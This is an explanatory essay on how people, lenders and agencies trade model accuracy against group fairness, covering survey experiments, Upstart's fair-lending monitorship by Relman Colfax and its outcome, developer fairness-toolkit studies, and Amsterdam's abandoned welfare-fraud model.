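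Finally, the scenarios differed in who lost money when the model was made more equal. In the loan experiment, the accurate algorithm wrongly refused 15 in every 100 qualified applicants, averaging the rates for men and women, and the equal-impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 in every 100 of each group. The equal-impact algorithm's extra mistakes must therefore have been loans to people who would default, which mainly hurt the bank. In the mortgage scenario, the extra mistakes meant higher interest for low-risk clients, and participants were imagining themselves as clients. Many of them saw these errors as unfair in themselves. People may be more willing to spend a bank's money on equality than their own, though no study has tested this directly.

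### What hypothetical choices can show

The most reliable findings are comparisons within a single experiment. Because the features varied at random, larger losses caused the fall in stated support. The overall level of support is less reliable because it depends on the options offered. If Mourali and colleagues had offered losses of 2, 5 and 10 points in their first experiment, instead of 5, 10 and 20, people would have chosen the equal-impact algorithm in far more than 53.5% of cases.

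The participants also risked nothing by answering, unlike organisations that have money or legal risk at stake in their decisions. Mourali and colleagues caution that stated preferences may not match behaviour, and that people who have recently applied for loans may answer differently. Participants may also misunderstand the technology. One participant in Bosri and colleagues' survey wrote that AI "is not racist" and would treat everyone equally.

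Forcing people to choose between two models also hides how many would rather use neither. In 8 of the 12 versions of the bail survey, participants tended to prefer a human judge to either model. This preference was common even among people who considered both models unbiased, mostly because a judge can consider each case individually.

Votes can also go differently from surveys. Bansak and Paulson describe a 2020 referendum in which Californians rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Opponents spent about $10 million on a campaign that called the assessments discriminatory. Voters may have had other reasons, and they weren't choosing between an accurate algorithm and an equal one. Still, although survey respondents gave the gap little weight, it would be risky to infer that the public will accept an unequal algorithm once a campaign draws attention to the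 gap.

### Why a majority does not settle what a minority is owed

People who would lose from an unequal model are often outnumbered. In the first experiment by Mourali and colleagues, the predicted probability of choosing equal impact was 66% for Black participants and 54% for white participants, and 62% for women and 49% for men. But only 250 of the 1,975 participants were Black. If all of them had chosen equal impact every time, the overall share choosing it would have risen by only about 5 points. A poll gives a small group little protection because a mild preference for accuracy counts as much as a serious objection to being wrongly refused a loan.

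Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 25 of every 100 qualified applicants in a minority group and 5 of every 100 in the majority. If the minority applicants have a right to be judged as reliably as everyone else, the lender can't justify the difference by saying that most people prefer its model. Laws against discrimination exist partly because majorities have supported unequal rules. Bansak and Paulson similarly say of their own findings that policymakers still have to consider fairness for moral and legal reasons, even if the public gives it little weight.

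Majority support for equality has the same limits. When the gap was 20 points, most participants in the loan experiment were willing to adopt an equal-impact algorithm that was 10 points less accurate. That algorithm wrongly refuses 15 of every 100 qualified men instead of 5. The ten additional men it refuses can ask for a justification too, and majority support doesn't provide one.

Public preferences matter more once a regulator has ruled out the options that violate anyone's rights. Even then, Harrison and colleagues advise against deciding by a bare majority, since that would leave a large share of people unhappy. They want developers to disclose their trade-offs so that experts and the public can debate whether to use the model at all.

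## What lenders, developers and public agencies choose

An organisation may lose money by picking a fairer model, whereas people lose none by answering a survey, so the organisation's choices can be better evidence of how much it values a smaller gap between groups. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. The inference is valid only if the organisation knew its options and was free to choose among them.

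### What keeping the gap reveals

In the lending example, closing the gap costs 0.25 in profit per point. If a lender has seen the frontier and may use any rule on it, but still keeps the 30-point gap, it must value each point closed at less than 0.25. A lender that stops at a 10-point gap is harder to interpret, because it may be obeying a limit or it may value closing the first points more than the last.

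Other explanations for keeping the gap weaken the inference or defeat it.

| Why the lender kept the 30-point gap | What it must value each point at |
|---|---|
| It saw the frontier and could use separate cutoffs | Less than 0.25 |
| It saw the frontier but had to use one rule for everyone | Less than 0.75 |
| It could use separate cutoffs but thought group B's applicants at 0.75 would repay only 70% of the time | Less than 0.50 |
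| It never looked for alternatives | Unknown |

The second row is higher because the law bars separate cutoffs, the cheapest remedy, which triples the cost of closing each of the first 20 points. In the third row, the lender distrusts its scores and expects to lose 0.5 on each extra loan instead of 0.25. A lender that values each point at 0.4 would close the gap if it could use separate cutoffs and trusted its scores. In either of these two situations, it would act the same as a lender that places no value on closing the gap.

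Retraining a model a few dozen times to look for a fairer one usually takes little effort, so failing to do it is weak evidence of indifference to fairness. But a lender may have other reasons for not looking. A company that makes personal loans, for example, may take a legal risk by asking for applicants' race and usually has to estimate it.

A lender that closes its gap may not value fairness either. If it expects lawsuits and bad publicity over the gap to cost 10, it will spend 7.5 to close it purely to protect its profit.

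### How Upstart came to have a monitor

The best-documented real choice involves Upstart, a US company whose online platform assesses loan applications for banks and credit unions. Its model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early (which reduces the interest a lender earns). Upstart converts these predictions into an interest rate and declines the applicant if that rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum.

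The model also uses information about applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended colleges with mostly Black or Hispanic students were charged more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed this. After questions from US senators and talks with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation, it began grouping colleges by graduates' incomes instead of students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group counted, on average, the same as other colleges.

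Upstart made these changes before any independent testing began. They show that it would act under pressure, but not how much accuracy or profit it would give up for fairness.

On December 1, 2020, the three organisations agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. LDF announced that the arrangement would last two years, but it continued until March 2024. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, and gave the monitor access to data and modelling techniques that companies rarely share.

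### The disparities the monitor found

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) gives the monitor's first test results, based on applications from the first quarter of 2021. Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate. Women's approval rate was also lower than men's, but the ratio was above 90%. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants did at least as well as their comparison groups. The disparity for Black applicants remained in the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022.

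Relman Colfax treated the disparity as a reason to search for a fairer model, not as proof of illegal discrimination. It set the threshold at 90%, stricter than the 80% rule from employment law, because developers can change and retest an automated lending model more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test.

A threshold also helps when a change affects several groups. In the monitor's hypothetical example, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 68% to 88% but lowers the ratio for women from 99% to 98%. A rule against making any group worse off would block the change. With a 90% threshold, the new model is acceptable because the ratio for women is still well above 90%.

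National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reported that Upstart called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores". That may explain where the disparity came from, but it doesn't show whether choosing a better model could narrow it.

### Two fairer models and their price

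The monitor then searched for alternatives by dropping different combinations of inputs, adjusting the training settings and retraining. It ruled out any model that created a serious new disparity for another group. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2022) focuses on two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4. Both narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every tested group's ratio up to at least 90%.

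| Change compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Upstart's error measure (higher is worse) | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan offer | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Lenders' and investors' annual return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Upstart earns a fee when an applicant accepts a loan, so either model would have raised Upstart's revenue at first. The banks and investors that fund the loans would have borne the direct loss. Upstart would have suffered later if those funders had taken their money elsewhere.

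The profit figures may overstate the loss, because the monitor calculated them by assuming that Upstart's existing model was exactly right about every borrower. Any disagreement between the models therefore counted as a mistake by the alternative. When the monitor checked past loans, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. The calculation also left out declined applicants who would have repaid.

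Relman Colfax omitted the exact approval ratios from the public version to protect Upstart's confidential information. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much performance Model 2 would have lost, but not how much of the approval gap it would have closed. They can't calculate the trade-off between the two, even though this is the most open case available.

### When a fairer model performs comparably

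Whether Upstart should have adopted a model like Model 2 depended on how close its performance was to the original's. The legal test for alternatives sets no threshold for this, so the monitor, Relman Colfax, had to set its own. Some lenders accept a fixed loss, such as a 5% drop in a standard measure of accuracy. Relman Colfax instead based its threshold on how uncertain the original model's performance was.

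Developers often divide their data into several parts, train a model on all but one, and test it on the part left out. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, then average the errors. The average would differ slightly on new data. Using five parts, the monitor estimated that Upstart's average error had a standard error of 10 points, so a new average would fall within 10 points of the reported one about two times in three.

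The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it put the model into use, so any performance within 10 points of the average must meet its business needs. By this standard, Model 2 was acceptable but Model 4 was not.

Upstart argued that the monitor was making the wrong comparison. It preferred to test both models on the same parts of the data and measure the difference between them. Suppose, for example, that a model's error on five parts is 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020, and a fairer model's error is 5 points higher on every part. The first model's average is 1,000, with a standard error of about 7, so the fairer model's average of 1,005 is inside the monitor's range. But the fairer model did worse on all five parts, which Upstart's test would detect.

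Upstart has the better statistical argument. Any model predicts some parts of the data less accurately than others, and that variation is little help in judging which model is better. The monitor's range also narrows as testing becomes more thorough. If the monitor had used 15 test results, as Upstart did, the range would have been about 5 points and Model 2 would barely have passed. (The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow, because the 15 results were not independent.) A lender with more data would therefore have to accept a smaller loss for fairness, even if its business and applicants were the same.

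The monitor argued more convincingly that a difference can be easy to detect and still too small to matter. It tested this with a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative. On loans from the same years as most of the training data, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, after the training period, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the fairer model did better on two of the five parts. The test wasn't fully independent, because the monitor had used some of the later data to decide which inputs to drop.

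Model 2 was also practically identical to Upstart's model at identifying borrowers who would default. This suggests that much of Model 2's extra error came from mispredicting early repayment. Such errors matter to investors, but they are no reason to fear that the additional borrowers couldn't afford their loans.

Upstart's rule for updating its model counts against the monitor. A new model must normally reduce error by at least 1 point to justify the cost of an update. The monitor says that a company can't plausibly object to a loss that it treats as unimportant elsewhere. By the same reasoning, Upstart can plausibly say that losing 4.8 points matters, because it will replace its model to gain 1.

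### The impasse

Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor never asked it to adopt Model 2. Instead, the monitor asked Upstart to search for alternatives to its new models and to adopt any that narrowed a serious disparity and performed within the uncertainty range. Upstart rejected that range as the standard. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (March 2024) reported that the parties had reached an impasse and that the monitoring was over.

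The monitor's main reason for its standard was that a fairer version of a model will usually do slightly worse on the measure developers optimized the original for. A company that accepts only alternatives that match the original exactly will therefore rarely adopt one, and the monitor warned that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Stephen Hayes, who led the firm's team, told American Banker that small differences in accuracy during development are a poor guide to profit, because populations and the economy change.

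Upstart replied that, unlike an ordinary bank, it sells predictions to lenders and investors, who can withdraw their money if loans do worse than it promised. Its head of public policy, Nat Hoopes, added that bank regulators had given no sign of being comfortable with less accurate predictions of default, and pointed to the careless lending that preceded the subprime mortgage crisis. The comparison to that lending is weak for Model 2, which predicted default as well as the original, but stronger for Model 4, which would have extended credit to more people likely to default.

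The two sides also defined unfairness differently. Hoopes said there shouldn't be a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and that a company should look for a better model if it finds that its current one overpredicts default for some group. Checking for overprediction is a test of calibration, which a more accurate model will often pass more easily. The monitor was comparing approval rates, which can differ between groups even when every prediction is right.

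Upstart accepted most of the monitor's other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every update, and it adopted the 90% threshold for starting a search. It also developed its own search method, in which a second model is used to check the first for disparities and the results are fed back into training. Upstart said this could substantially reduce disparities without the loss of accuracy it objected to, but the monitor did not check the claim. Relman Colfax noted that, because of the cost of running the new method, Upstart planned to use it for disparities in approval only when a group's ratio fell below 80%. Between 80% and 90%, it would normally use an older method.

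The company also proposed a special purpose credit programme that would offer lower interest rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. Each lending partner would have decided whether to take part. The proposal was close to the economists' advice to leave the predictions alone and change the decisions. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse the programme but did not say whether they thought it was a good idea.

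In the joint press release on the final report, Upstart (2024) said its measures achieved "the same fairness objectives" as the monitor's. Nobody outside the company has published evidence for that. The monitor also found some pricing disparities that were too small to meet its threshold, but according to the release it found none.

### What Upstart's refusal reveals

Upstart's refusal to adopt Model 2, the fairer model, is better evidence of its priorities than most companies' choices are of theirs. The company had looked for alternatives and found one that the monitor considered good enough. Discrimination law did not clearly prevent the change, since Model 2 applied the same rule to every applicant. Doubts about the estimates don't explain the refusal either. Lenders usually hesitate because they fear the fairer model will do worse than the tests suggest, but here Upstart trusted the measured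 difference between the models and the monitor doubted it.

The refusal shows that Upstart put measured accuracy ahead of a narrower approval gap, at least when it had to choose alone. The ratios are confidential, so we don't know how large the rejected improvement would have been. If Upstart's own method works as well as the company says, the company may have given up little fairness by refusing the monitor's standard.

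Upstart's refusal in 2024 does not clearly show what it would support as a rule for all lenders, because a company may accept a loss that its rivals must also accept, even if it would refuse to bear that loss alone. After the monitoring ended, the company asked regulators, in *The State of Fair-Lending Testing*, to define how much accuracy a lender should be willing to lose for a more inclusive programme.

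Several parties also shared the decision. Upstart built the model, while its partners set the maximum interest rates and supplied the money. Relman Colfax pointed out that a bank with a low maximum rate will tend to have larger disparities in approvals, while a bank with a high one will approve more people but may have larger disparities in price. An approval gap on the platform therefore doesn't show what any one party preferred.

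### What has happened since

No regulator has set the standard that Upstart asked for. The CFPB instead dropped the disparate-impact test under ECOA, which covers most of Upstart's lending. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had also removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations. Rouzer reports that LDF is now helping to represent the groups that sued over the CFPB's rule in October.

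On July 23, 2026, two days after the CFPB's rule took effect, the OCC gave preliminary approval for Upstart to open its own national bank. The approval letter, *Corporate Decision #1382* (2026), requires the bank to hold a minimum amount of capital, to get permission before significantly changing its business plan, and to have a programme for managing model risk. It sets no condition about testing for group disparities or adopting fairer alternatives. The bank will have to obey discrimination law whether or not the letter mentions it, including the Fair Housing Act for loans secured on homes, so the omission doesn't show that the OCC weighed fairness against other goals and decided against it.

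Upstart's new bank will change who makes the choice. Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, reports that the bank will become the platform's "primary originator", replacing the partner banks that are now the official lenders. Upstart, which already makes the predictions, will then also be responsible for more of the lending decisions. But investors will still buy the loans, so Upstart will still be concerned about their confidence.

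Upstart continues to publish comparisons between its model and a more traditional one. Its *2025 Access to Credit Report* says the Upstart model could approve more applicants at lower average interest rates. Upstart designed the traditional model itself because it doesn't have the full details of other lenders' models. Even if the comparison is sound, it doesn't answer the monitor's question, because a model that is fairer and more accurate than an old one may still have a fairer alternative that performs only slightly worse.

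### What developers choose when they can see the options

Managers usually choose among the models that developers show them, so a developer who presents only the most accurate one has made the choice for them. *Fairkit, Fairkit, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, 2020) tested whether better tools would change which models developers pick. The paper's toolkit, fairkit-learn, trains and evaluates large numbers of models, then displays the Pareto frontier of fairness and quality.

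In a study with 54 students, those who used fairkit-learn chose models with a better balance of fairness and quality than those who used scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, or IBM's fairness toolkit. The fairkit-learn users' models were up to 67% fairer and up to 10% more accurate than the models students were likely to train with scikit-learn.

A student who picks a model that is both less accurate and less fair than another most likely never found the better one, so the choice doesn't show a preference for accuracy. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary development can produce unfair models by default. It is weaker evidence of what developers would do on the frontier, where making a model fairer means giving up some accuracy. The participants were also students, with no customers or manager to satisfy.

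Interviews with developers suggest that showing them the frontier would solve only part of the problem. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies about how they compare a system's performance across groups. The teams had trouble choosing measures, deciding which groups to compare and finding suitable data. A team with no data on group membership can't draw a frontier. The teams also worked under business pressure to put customers ahead of marginalised groups.

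In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng and colleagues (2022) watched practitioners think aloud while trying out fairness toolkits. They concluded that the toolkits should do more to help people relate the fairness measures to their own applications and discuss the results with colleagues. Without that help, whoever has the authority to accept lower profit may never learn that a fairer option exists.

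### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Public agencies have to weigh fairness against how well a model does its job, even though they don't have to maximise profit. Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model for deciding which welfare applications the city should investigate for errors or fraud. The city wanted it to choose cases better than caseworkers did and to treat groups more equally. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the model in 2025.

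When developers tested the first version, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. They changed the weights on the training records to reduce this gap, and the city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. In that trial, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women too often, and it was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, ended the project.

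The city's decision to stop using the model reveals almost nothing about how much efficiency it would trade for fairness, because by the end there was little efficiency to give up. The model was less fair than the caseworkers and no better at the job, so even a city that cared only about catching errors would have had good reason to drop it.

Amsterdam's earlier decisions are more informative. The city measured the model's bias before using it, tried to correct the bias, and checked again on real applications, when it could have deployed the first version and waited for complaints. This shows that the city was willing to spend time and money on fairness, but not how many missed errors in applications it would have accepted for a fairer model.

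The city's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had opposed the project because it objected to using an algorithm to judge welfare applicants at all. No adjustment to the weights could have met that objection. The council could advise, but the city made the decision.
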